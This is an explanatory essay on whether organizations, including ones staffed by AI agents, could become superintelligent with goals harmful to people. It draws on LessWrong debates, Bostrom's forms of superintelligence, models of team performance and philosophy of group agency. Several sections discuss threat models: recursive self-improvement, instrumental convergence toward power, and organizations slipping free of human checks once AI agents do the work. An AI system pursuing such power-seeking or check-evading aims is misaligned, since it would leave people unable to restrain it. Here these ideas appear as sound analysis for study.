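# Would Superintelligent Organizations Be Unfriendly to Humanity? How Incentives Shape What Organizations Want

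## What would it mean for an organization to be superintelligent and unfriendly?

An organization is a group of people who coordinate their work for some purpose, together with the information technology they use to do it. Examples include companies, states, armies, universities and charities. Organizations build airliners, run vaccination campaigns and fight wars, which no person could do alone. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded that organizations already resemble powerful minds with goals of their own, and have asked whether those goals are good for people.

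A superintelligent organization would be far better than any individual human or existing organization at most kinds of thinking. Its goals would be unfriendly if pursuing them effectively would seriously harm people, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The term comes from debates about AI safety, in which a "friendly" AI is one whose goals are good for humanity, so even a courteous company can be unfriendly in this sense.

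### Benthall's argument

Sebastian Benthall, who studies collective intelligence, put the worry in a compact form in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong from around the turn of 2012 to 2013. Many readers of the site feared an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI becomes clever enough to improve its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and soon leaves people far behind. Benthall summarized their reasoning and applied it to organizations. With the steps written out, his argument runs as follows:

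1. Organizations have preferences and a great deal of power to satisfy them. Economists routinely model a firm or a government with a preference function, which ranks outcomes from better to worse.
2. Many organizations are more intelligent than any person, at least in the skills that their goals call for.
3. They work to become more intelligent still. They hire analysts, buy software and computing power, and sometimes pay for AI research.
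4. An intelligence that exceeds ours and keeps enhancing itself is dangerous if its motives are sufficiently unlike human ones.
5. So if any of these organizations has motives that far from ours (if it is "mean", in Benthall's word), people should worry about it.

Benthall's conclusion is conditional, and he did not argue that any particular organization was mean. This was his first post on the site, and he stopped there to see how readers would take it. The title is easy to misread. He was unworried about machines because he thought organizations were the more pressing problem.

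Readers criticized nearly every step of the argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI-safety nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, had already told Benthall that he would call an agent superhuman only if it matched or beat people at just about every skill, including music and theorem-proving. Benthall preferred to count only the skills that bear on an entity's own goals, so an oil company's inability to compose music would not count against it. Benthall's standard is much easier to meet (a chess program meets it), and whether today's organizations are superintelligent depends heavily on which standard one adopts.

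The objection that troubled Benthall most was to the first premise. One reader argued that organizations have no goals, only leaders do, and that leaders' goals often conflict with what their followers want. Benthall replied that this assumes an autocrat in charge. In many open-source software projects, the developers decide by consensus what to change, and some use the program they are writing to coordinate the work, so the group improves its own tools as it goes. Such projects are a fair example of a group with no single leader whose goals could stand in for the group's, but they are a less convincing example of danger, since a volunteer project that maintains a text editor has little power over anyone.

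A critic granted that organizations get better at what they do but argued that the gains had always been modest. If an organization could easily become far more powerful, and had the motive, he reasoned, it would have done so already. Benthall answered that an organization thinks with computers as well as brains, so the size of the human brain doesn't limit it. The critic himself thought that a wholly digital organization could modify itself much more easily, in which case his argument would fail, but that existing organizations were not wholly digital.

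Another reader replied that organizations consist mostly of people and act mostly through them, which limits how far they can pursue aims their own members reject. This is probably the best reason for calm in the exchange, but it protects insiders better than outsiders, and the reader conceded that a team might conceivably build an AI that was friendly only to the team. A different reader asked whether Google, with its huge data centers, really consists mostly of humans, and was told that the data centers have little agency and the humans have the rest. That seems right for machines that store and retrieve data, but it would not cover an organization that handed its decisions to AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision.

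### Three forms of superintelligence

Benthall wrote before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied much of the vocabulary people now use on this subject. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, her October 2014 notes for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system, and it improves when it gains more minds or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, roughly as people do work that other animals cannot.

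An organization made of people belongs to the collective form, so it does well on tasks that many people can work on at once, but it loses time to communication and cannot speed up work in which each step must wait for the one before. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

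She also observes that companies and governments are slower than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee may step in at once, but that is one person reacting at a person's speed. Any intelligence the company itself contributed came earlier, perhaps over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put an alert employee in the store.

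A superintelligent organization might not stay slow, for two reasons given in Bostrom's chapter. First, he argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they all have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in what they can do directly. A large and very well-run company could pay for research that produced a faster or deeper kind of mind, which is close to Benthall's third premise. Second, the chapter lists the advantages of digital minds. Their components could run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Their owners could edit and copy them at will, and the copies could share the same goals. An organization includes its computers, so it would gradually gain these advantages as software took over its members' work. It would also have fewer internal disagreements, which can slow down a bad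 plan.

### Three senses of "mean"

Benthall used "mean" for an organization whose motives are very unlike a human being's. That description covers at least three situations that call for different remedies: malice, indifference, and a conflict of interest that nobody chose.

Suppose a company can save $2 million a year by dumping waste into a river, but this would cost a town downstream $10 million a year in illness and lost fishing. Economists call the town's loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Let *w* be the weight the company gives to a dollar of the town's loss, compared with a dollar of its own, when it makes decisions. The company gains from dumping, by its own reckoning, whenever 2 is greater than 10*w*, or *w* is below 0.2.

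If the company is malicious, *w*, the weight it gives the town's losses, is negative. It counts the town's suffering as a gain and might dump its waste even at some expense to itself. If the company is indifferent, *w* is zero. Nobody there wishes the townspeople ill, but any saving is reason enough to dump, and the town falls just as sick as it would under malice. Even a company that gave the town's losses a weight of 0.1 would still gain by dumping. Greater intelligence would not help the town if *w* stayed the same, because the company would find more savings of this kind and better ways around the rules against them.

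Suppose five factories share the river and every manager has a *w* of 1, so that each cares about the town as much as about the company. Customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so a factory that treats its waste has to charge more, loses its orders and closes. Each manager therefore either dumps waste or loses the business to someone who does, and the five factories together treat the river as though *w* were zero. Better managers would not end this conflict, which nobody chose, but a law binding all five factories would. A fine of more than $2 million a year would be enough to stop a single indifferent company from dumping, provided that the company could not evade it.

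### Four borrowed terms

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves or affects want. The people it serves can want different things from the other people it affects. For example, a company that dumps waste to raise its dividend may be well aligned with its shareholders but badly aligned with the town where it dumps the waste.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The thesis is about what is possible and leaves open which goals are likely. If it holds for organizations as well as machines, which is a separate question, then we can't infer that an organization means well from the fact that it is highly intelligent.

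Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, money and influence. For example, a children's charity and a tobacco company both want financial reserves and influence over legislators. Benthall's third premise also rests on this idea, since greater intelligence is useful for nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence implies that an organization could conflict with people over resources even if its final goal had nothing to do with people.

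The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests instead of their own. The standard example in economics is a company's shareholders (the principals) and its managers (the agents), who know far more about the daily business than the shareholders do. An organization has this problem at every level, from the board and the chief executive down to a supervisor and a clerk. It can therefore act in unfriendly ways either because subordinates faithfully carry out a harmful aim or because they quietly bend a decent one to suit themselves. Tighter control from the top fixes the second problem but makes the first worse.

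### What people conclude from the comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, has noticed that people who compare companies to misaligned superintelligences draw three incompatible lessons, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that companies threaten human values and that society should control them much more tightly, or even abolish them. Others note that companies played a large part in the enormous growth in wealth and well-being over the last couple of centuries, with fairly minor side effects. They conclude that if this is what misaligned superintelligence looks like, AI is nothing to fear. A third group thinks that companies cause real problems but that societies have learned to control them, so people who hope to control AI may be able to learn from the methods that work on companies.

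Miles addresses the third camp and leaves the dispute between the first two unresolved. One of his own observations, however, weakens the reassurance that the second camp draws from history. Companies are relatively controllable in large part because they react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them. Their good record therefore tells us much less about an organization that could think and respond at the speed of software. The alarmed camp, for its part, cannot show that a company does more harm than good just by pointing out that its goals differ from humanity's. A business that seeks only profit may still have to please its customers to earn any.

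A participant in the discussion of Benthall's post also made the third camp's case. He proposed that anyone who fears a runaway AI should begin with an easier problem, making an existing organization friendly. He argued that people have time to work on this problem and real cases to study, and that companies and governments are not too clever for humans to understand their aims. If people can't manage that, he said, they have no hope with AI. Others answered that the organizational problem may not be easier, because designers of organizations have to work with people who lie, embezzle, and forget or misread instructions, while programmers start with components that follow instructions. If so, failing to make companies friendly would be little evidence about whether people can make AI friendly. The lessons would still matter to anyone concerned with organizations themselves.

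Whether a superintelligent organization would be unfriendly depends on several questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others. Could an organization become that capable, or would the difficulty of coordinating people prevent it? Does it have goals of its own, or only those of whoever is in charge? If it has its own goals, what are they, and would people suffer if it pursued them much more effectively than any organization does now? Members may refuse to carry out a harmful plan, and courts, customers and rivals may punish it, but those checks might not last if the organization no longer needed people to do its work. Greater intelligence might also change what an organization pursues, for better or worse, and its founders might or might not be able to fix its goals in advance. A powerful organization with humane goals would be a great benefit, and a callous one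 that could get little done would cause mostly minor harm, so serious harm requires an organization that is highly capable, has harmful goals and is not restrained.

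## Are today's organizations already superintelligent?

Organizations pass some tests of superintelligence easily and fail others badly, so the answer depends partly on which test you accept. Benthall thought that many organizations had already overtaken individual people in intelligence, and others before and after him have compared companies with thinking machines.

### Companies as artificial minds

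In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that a corporation fits a standard textbook definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of its members. Some of its reasoning follows fixed business procedures. The rest begins with one person's decision, which other members check against the company's goals before anyone acts on it.

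Kuipers claims less than Benthall. He calls corporations intelligent agents but says they lack imagination, meaning the ability to envision something that does not yet exist. Apple depended on Steve Jobs for that, and Kuipers thinks individuals are far better at inventive design than any committee.

Phil Goetz went further in the LessWrong post *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). He described corporations as AIs that use people as components and have more intellectual capacity than a person, but he thought them badly designed, roughly on the level of 1970s AI. They pass orders down the hierarchy well but information up it poorly, and they are even worse at adding up small correlations in what their members have noticed. Suppose forty branch managers each see a slight rise in complaints about the same part. None of them has much reason to raise the alarm, though their reports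 together would reveal a defect.

A participant in the discussion of Benthall's post made a better case for bureaucracy. He said the staff of a McDonald's probably couldn't work out from scratch how to run a restaurant, but with a blueprint from headquarters they can produce a safe hamburger on demand. The company can do something its local staff could not have planned, even if the result is unremarkable.

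### Versatility and efficiency

None of the organizations Muehlhauser and Benthall discussed meets Muehlhauser's standard of all-round skill. Muehlhauser said that a company may be better than the median person at digging oil wells, but none is also better at writing novels and proving theorems. Many of them do meet Benthall's looser standard, which counts only the skills relevant to an organization's goals. A participant objected that this standard would also make Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a general intelligence, since it had every skill its one goal required. He argued that what matters is the capacity to learn new skills, as people can learn to play the flute even though humans didn't evolve with flutes.

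Benthall's answer was that an organization in need of a flute-player hires one. This shows that a company can be versatile, because it can hire people with almost any human skill. It doesn't show that the company is superhuman at any of them, since the flute-player still plays like a human. Robert Miles similarly argues that specialists give a company a wider range of skills than any individual has, but don't make it better than the best person in each field. That range may not help at all on a task that people can't divide. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, won a game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

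Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety theorist, proposed a stricter test in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. You cannot predict the direction of any bias in an epistemically efficient agent's estimates. An instrumentally efficient agent's strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Share prices come close to the epistemic standard, so anyone who claims to predict 10% monthly moves in the shares of the largest American companies is almost certainly mistaken. A modern chess program meets the instrumental standard relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that any odd-looking move is a good one.

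Companies meet neither standard. If an informed outsider says that a company could earn 10% more by doing something differently, nobody can dismiss the claim without examining it. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had recognized as a mistake for years. The mistake persisted because investors had no way to profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

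A commenter on the page replied that efficiency is sufficient for many of the effects people care about but necessary for almost none of them. In other words, a system that is smarter than people in some ways already raises most of the safety problems. That seems right, since an army can make blunders that any historian could point out and still conquer its neighbors. Yudkowsky's test shows that people can still outthink companies on particular points, which helps anyone trying to control one, but it is little guide to how much a company can do.

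AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to Bostrom's collective form, because they excel at work that can be split into many pieces that individual people can handle, such as engineering a smartphone or running a worldwide chain of coffee shops. However, no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists in Einstein's place would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

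### How good is a team's best idea?

The claim about Einstein is an intuition, but Miles built a simple model of the same problem. He assumes the quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each of the *n* people in a team proposes one idea, and the team keeps the best.

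The expected quality of the winning idea is 100 + 20*m*, where *m* is the expected value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For two people, *m* is 1/√π, or about 0.56, which gives 111. For 100 people it is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24, which gives 150 and 165. Miles quoted lower figures from his own simulation (107, about 125 and about 135), which would fit a standard deviation of roughly 11 instead of the 20 he stated.

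His conclusion still holds after the correction. For large teams, *m* grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *n*, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Growing from 10 people to 100 adds 19 points, while growing from 100 to 1,000 adds 15. A team of seven billion would reach about 228. One person working alone would match the typical choice of a 1,000-person team only about once in 1,700 attempts, but every idea the team adopts still came from a single human.

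Miles points out that even this overestimates companies, for two reasons. First, colleagues who share the same training and read the same reports tend to have similar ideas, but the model treats their ideas as independent. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is *c*, the team's gain over one person is multiplied by √(1 − *c*). Second, the model assumes that the team recognizes its best idea. If the judges' scores correlate with true quality at *r*, the gain is multiplied by *r*. The table shows each effect separately, with *c* or *r* set at 0.5.

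| People in the team | Independent ideas, perfect judges | Similar ideas (*c* = 0.5) | Fallible judges (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |
| 7 billion | 228 | 190 | 164 |

A thousand people do worse than a hundred independent ones if they think alike or have mediocre judges. Fallible judgment is probably the harder problem to fix at the highest levels of performance. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert thought looked like a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. A company of Go players would almost certainly have rejected it if one of them had suggested it.

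Experiments on small groups give Miles's model mixed support. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several of them. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems nobody solved, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually caught the error. This suggests that people judge one another's ideas reasonably well on problems of that size. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. The model would have predicted a rise from 111 for pairs to about 121 for groups of four.

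### Throughput and latency

Most of what companies do resembles processing large numbers of insurance claims more than having one brilliant idea, and they far outperform individuals at such work. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes from start to finish. Suppose 1,000 clerks each need two days to settle a claim. Together they settle 500 a day. Hiring another 1,000 clerks doubles throughput to 1,000 a day, but each customer still waits two days.

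Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes this limit. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence, *n* equal workers can finish it at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one worker. When a tenth of the job is sequential, 1,000 workers are at most 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 10 times as fast.

The formula ignores the time that workers spend talking to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and 1,000 people form 499,500, so large organizations need hierarchies that spare most members from dealing with most others. A participant in the discussion of Benthall's post estimated that people take in speech or text at no more than 60 bits per second, compared with 10 million for the optic nerve, and called this a serious bottleneck. Benthall thought the participant underrated information technology. The pharmacy chain CVS, for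 instance, records what its customers buy and mines the data to decide how to price goods and stock its shelves, which no person could do. The participant answered that this works by removing people from the process, so the results are only as good as the algorithms.

### Do organizations improve themselves recursively?

Nobody in the discussion denied that organizations improve, but participants disagreed about whether the improvements are recursive, meaning that each one helps produce the next. One critic argued that an AI could rewrite its own source code, whereas a company can replace or rearrange its people but cannot redesign their minds. Benthall gave the example of a software company whose developers maintain their own issue tracker, the program they use to manage bugs and new features. A better tracker helps them improve all their software, including the tracker. Another participant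 mentioned Eclipse, a programming tool that its developers use to write Eclipse itself.

The critic accepted that such improvements lead to further improvements but thought the effect much too weak, and he suggested comparing 0.9*ˣ* with 1.1*ˣ* on a calculator. Suppose each round of improvement enables another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, the gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their total never exceeds 10 times the first gain. If *k* is 1.1, the gain grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds and 117 times after fifty, and the total has no limit. The critic believed that *k* was much less than 1 for companies, but he offered no measurement.

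His opponent replied that some companies, and the economy as a whole, already grow exponentially. This doesn't settle the matter, because a company can grow by hiring more people or buying other people's inventions, without its own improvements building on each other. A *k* below 1 also means that the gains get smaller, but his opponent seemed to take it to mean that the company shrinks.

The length of each round matters as much as *k*. In the comments on *The UFAI among us*, one reader suggested that a corporation sent back to the 1950s with today's methods, but only the technology of the time, would rapidly outmaneuver its rivals. He regarded ten years as a fast cycle of self-improvement, which others found absurd. With *k* at 1.1 and ten years to a round, gains would be 2.6 times as large after a century. With one week to a round, they would be 142 times as large after a year. People take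 months to retrain and departments take years to reorganize, so a human organization with a *k* above 1 might still leave everyone else plenty of time to respond.

### What AI staff change

All these arguments assumed that people do most of an organization's thinking. In two projects in autumn 2026, AI agents did most of it. Both projects translated famous proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

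*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate into Lean the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and some 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the most substantial one, in which the published proof of a key step was wrong although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues took another route around the flawed proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

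The AI company Anthropic did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Its first successful attempt, published in September, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Anthropic notes that the job had been expected to take years. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), 1,000 agents then produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. The agents were given 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the September version. One agent led and 999 helped, and the team worked out the rest of its organization itself. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the September one.

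The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but not all of the speedup can be attributed to the larger team, since it also had a newer model and the 47 lemmas. Both projects also followed routes that people had already found, so they are better evidence of enormous throughput than of ideas beyond human reach. Better evidence of such ideas comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports that the same model helped to solve two open problems in the physics of black holes.

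Some of the older limits no longer apply to such teams. A participant in Benthall's discussion complained that training two people to understand a program takes about twice as long as training one, but an organization can start a thousand equally skilled copies of a trained agent on the same day. It can also buy lower latency, which companies could not get by hiring more people. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Some work must still happen in sequence, but each step takes less time.

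Lean also removes the need for human judges, at least in mathematics, because it can confirm that a proof is valid even if nobody on the team would have recognized it as a good idea. This is probably the most important change where it applies, but few organizations have anything like Lean for their main decisions. A company choosing a strategy or a new product may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and its judges remain as fallible as before. Copying may even make the problem of similar ideas worse, since a thousand copies of one model probably share many blind spots.

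Communication can compensate for some of this. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a directory but had no assigned roles with agents working separately, using a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A team of *k* communicating agents did as well as 4*k* independent ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In Miles's model, quadrupling a team from 100 to 400 would raise its best idea only from 150 to 159. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve, which cannot happen in a model where the team just picks one member's idea. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may do better when computing power is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress.

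AI staff also weaken the main argument against recursive improvement, which is that a company cannot redesign its members' minds. An AI company can retrain its agents, and Anthropic says the new model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is the Eclipse example with a much more powerful tool. But *k* is still unmeasured, because a large gain in one round does not show that the next will be larger.

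Coordinating AI agents remains difficult. In Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proof solved the problem for the 11-day run, and the team of 1,000 used a shared database to claim tasks and log finished work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they must work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

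The difficulty is greater when agents answer to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested frontier models in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. A large company, where sales, engineering and finance want different things from the same budget, is more like these settings than like a team of agents all trying to prove the same theorem.

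## Can an organization have goals that its members do not share?

One of Benthall's readers argued that organizations have no goals themselves and only their leaders do. If so, a superintelligent organization would be as friendly as whoever ran it. Philosophers who study group agency have a good counterexample, in which the members of a group all vote honestly and the group adopts a plan that every one of them opposes.

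### What makes a group an agent?

A group agent is an organization that forms beliefs and aims and acts on them consistently enough to count as an agent itself. The best-known account comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who begin with a definition of agency that mentions neither people nor groups. List (2019) gives its three conditions in *Group Responsibility*. An agent must have beliefs, or states that represent how things are, and goals or desires, which represent how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals, guided by its beliefs.

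These conditions are not hard to meet. List grants that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Calling a company an agent therefore implies little about how clever it is. Some groups still don't meet the conditions. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street have no common beliefs or aims to act on, and List thinks that even striking workers usually remain separate agents who are cooperating.

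The philosopher Peter French used the term "corporate internal decision structure" for what makes the acts of individuals count as acts of a company. It consists of a chart of positions and who answers to whom, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. Those rules normally include a check that the decision fits company policy. Suppose two of a company's three directors vote to buy a rival, one because she expects a higher salary at a larger firm and the other because he is an old friend of the rival's owner. If the vote followed the proper procedure and the company has a policy of expansion, French would say the company bought its rival in order to expand, although neither director voted for that reason.

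Critics replied that companies often make decisions in ways that organization charts don't show. A chief executive may settle a matter over dinner and have the board approve it a week later. This is a serious problem for learning a company's aims from its official documents, but less serious for the general idea, because informal habits about who decides are also a decision structure.

### The vote on the pay sacrifice

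In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay raise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the safety measure would be effective and each of them could bear the loss of pay, but not otherwise. Three employees judge the matter as follows.

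| Question | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could each of us bear the loss? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we make the sacrifice? | No | No | No | No |

Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three would vote against the sacrifice if the chair put it to a direct vote. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the chair instead calls a vote on each premise and the group accepts the conclusion that follows, it gives up its raise.

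Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule its members. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found the same pattern in courts. For example, in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices thought that a government informant had coerced the defendant's confession, and five thought that using it at his trial had not been harmless, but only four thought both. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's view on that point and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial.

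A better way of counting votes would not remove the dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of opinions, so long as each member's own opinions are consistent;
- count every member equally;
- settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

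To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of the other demands. It usually gives up the third, so its position on one question depends partly on what its members think about other questions.

Pettit argues that even groups that never vote on premises would face the dilemma over time. Suppose that a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending too. Some members would cut other programs to pay for more defense, some would cut defense to pay for other programs, and some would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's budget is consistent, but a majority opposes new taxes, a majority wants more defense spending, and a majority wants more spending on other programs. An opinion poll of the whole population might give the same inconsistent result without anyone being at fault,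 but a party that campaigned on it would be ridiculed. The party therefore has to let some of its earlier decisions settle later ones, whatever its members now prefer.

The example refutes Anthony Quinton's view, from the 1970s, that saying a group believes something only means that all or most of its members believe it. Pettit's employees judge as a group that the sacrifice is worth making, but none of them individually believes it is. When the chair announces that the group will give up its raise, the group intends to do so, but no individual employee does yet. The employees form that intention afterwards, because of the group's decision.

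However, the employees all want much the same things, a safe workplace and decent pay, and disagree only about facts. Their group has a plan that none of them shares, but not an ultimate goal that none of them shares. An organization can acquire such a goal more simply, by binding itself to a charter or to a founder's instructions. For example, the trustees of an old bequest may have to spend it on a cause that no living person cares about.

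The example also doesn't show that a group does harm when it departs from its members' views. Whether Pettit's employees have made a mistake depends on how good their judgment is. Suppose that each premise is initially as likely to be true as false, that the premises are independent, and that each employee judges any premise correctly with probability *p*, making errors independently of the others. When two employees accept a premise and one rejects it, the rejection cancels out one acceptance, so the premise is true with probability *p*. The probability that all three premises are true is *p*³, which exceeds one half only if the employees are right more than about 79% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the probability is 0.34, so the group was probably unwise to give up its raise. If they are right 90% of the time, it is 0.73, so the employees were probably wrong to oppose the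 sacrifice.

The effect on outsiders can also be good or bad. If directors hold separate votes on whether dumping waste is legal, profitable and unlikely to cause a scandal, they might approve dumping that each of them opposes. Separate votes might also lead them to approve a treatment plant that each of them opposes.

### Do only individuals act?

Kirk Ludwig defends a reductionist view of groups, on which only individuals are agents. On his analysis, "we built a boat" means roughly that each of us contributed to building it and nobody else did, so the sentence doesn't introduce an additional agent called "we". Companies are harder to analyze this way because a few people act for everyone and the company outlives them all. Ludwig explains such cases by the roles that people agree to recognize. When a spokesperson announces a merger, her words count as the company's announcement because the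 people concerned accept a rule that gives her words that status.

A reductionist can describe the pay sacrifice without positing a mind beyond those of the three employees. Each employee intended to go along with whatever followed from the votes on the premises, and then did so. Pettit accepts that an exact copy of the employees, including their willingness to follow the procedure, would reproduce the group's judgments. He also thinks it is always up to each individual whether to act for the group or put their own priorities first. But he still counts the group as a further agent, because it must keep its own judgments consistent and so cannot simply adopt those of its members.

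This disagreement makes little difference to whether organizations can be dangerous, though it may matter for the philosophy of mind and for deciding whom to blame. An organization can be dangerous if people following a procedure jointly do something that none of them wanted, and Ludwig can agree that this may happen.

A more practical objection is that treating a group as a single agent hides how its members maneuver to get their way. Employee A opposes the sacrifice but thinks the danger is serious. If A pretends to think otherwise, that premise loses by two votes to one and the sacrifice fails. B and C could each block it the same way. So the group gives up its raise only if all three, despite opposing the sacrifice, choose not to block it. The objection is strong for a small committee that votes on everything at one sitting. It is weaker for a large organization, where different departments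 may settle the premises months apart without knowing what decision will depend on them.

Others say that a company has no single aim because its people want different things. List replies in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a group whose members disagree deeply about what it should do can still be an agent, provided that we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behavior. Economists explain much of what firms do by assuming that firms maximize profit, though this may not be what firms really pursue. Scholars of international relations modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game, although officials within each government disagreed.

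Physicists believe in gravity because they cannot explain the motion of objects without it, and List thinks social scientists have a similar, provisional reason to believe in group agents. That reason is weaker when treating a group as a single agent explains its behavior poorly. If a company's sales department keeps promising products that its engineering department keeps canceling, an analyst would do better to treat the two departments as separate agents. An organization can thus be one agent in some of its dealings and several in others.

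The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires less for agency than List does. In Dennett's view, a thing is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behavior, over a wide range of cases, by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and there is no further question of whether it really has them. People treat a computer this way when they play chess against it and ask what it is trying to do with its bishop. List regards successful prediction as good evidence of agency but thinks agency itself consists in having the right internal states.

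An "as if" goal is often enough for people who live near a factory. If the factory behaves as if it wanted to cut costs above all else, they can expect it to dump waste and can take precautions, whether or not it really has desires. But an "as if" goal only summarizes how an organization has behaved so far. A company that has always behaved as if it wanted satisfied customers may have done so only because they could go elsewhere. If it became so capable that its customers had no alternative, observers would learn this too late. What its decision procedures actually aim at would then matter, so List's more demanding question is the better one to ask about a superintelligent organization.

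### Group agents and AI systems

Kuipers called corporations artificial creatures because they fit a textbook definition of an agent. List reaches a similar view by a different argument and considers what it implies for responsibility. He suggests that a group agent is an AI system whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Both kinds of system combine information from many sources and revise their beliefs when new information arrives. Both also need to be consistent as a whole, which is difficult when their parts disagree. Many philosophers of mind think that agency depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If so, a group of people connected by rules and meetings could be an agent, just as a system of neurons or circuits could.

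List also points out that a group's judgments depend entirely on its members' judgments and the procedure that combines them, while the designers and operators of an AI system only help to cause its judgments, much as parents help to cause the character of an adult child. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents would become less like the group and more like the AI system in this respect. In Pettit's example, people judged every premise, and any one of those people could have blocked the result. If AI agents judged the premises, the company might adopt a plan that no human in it had considered.

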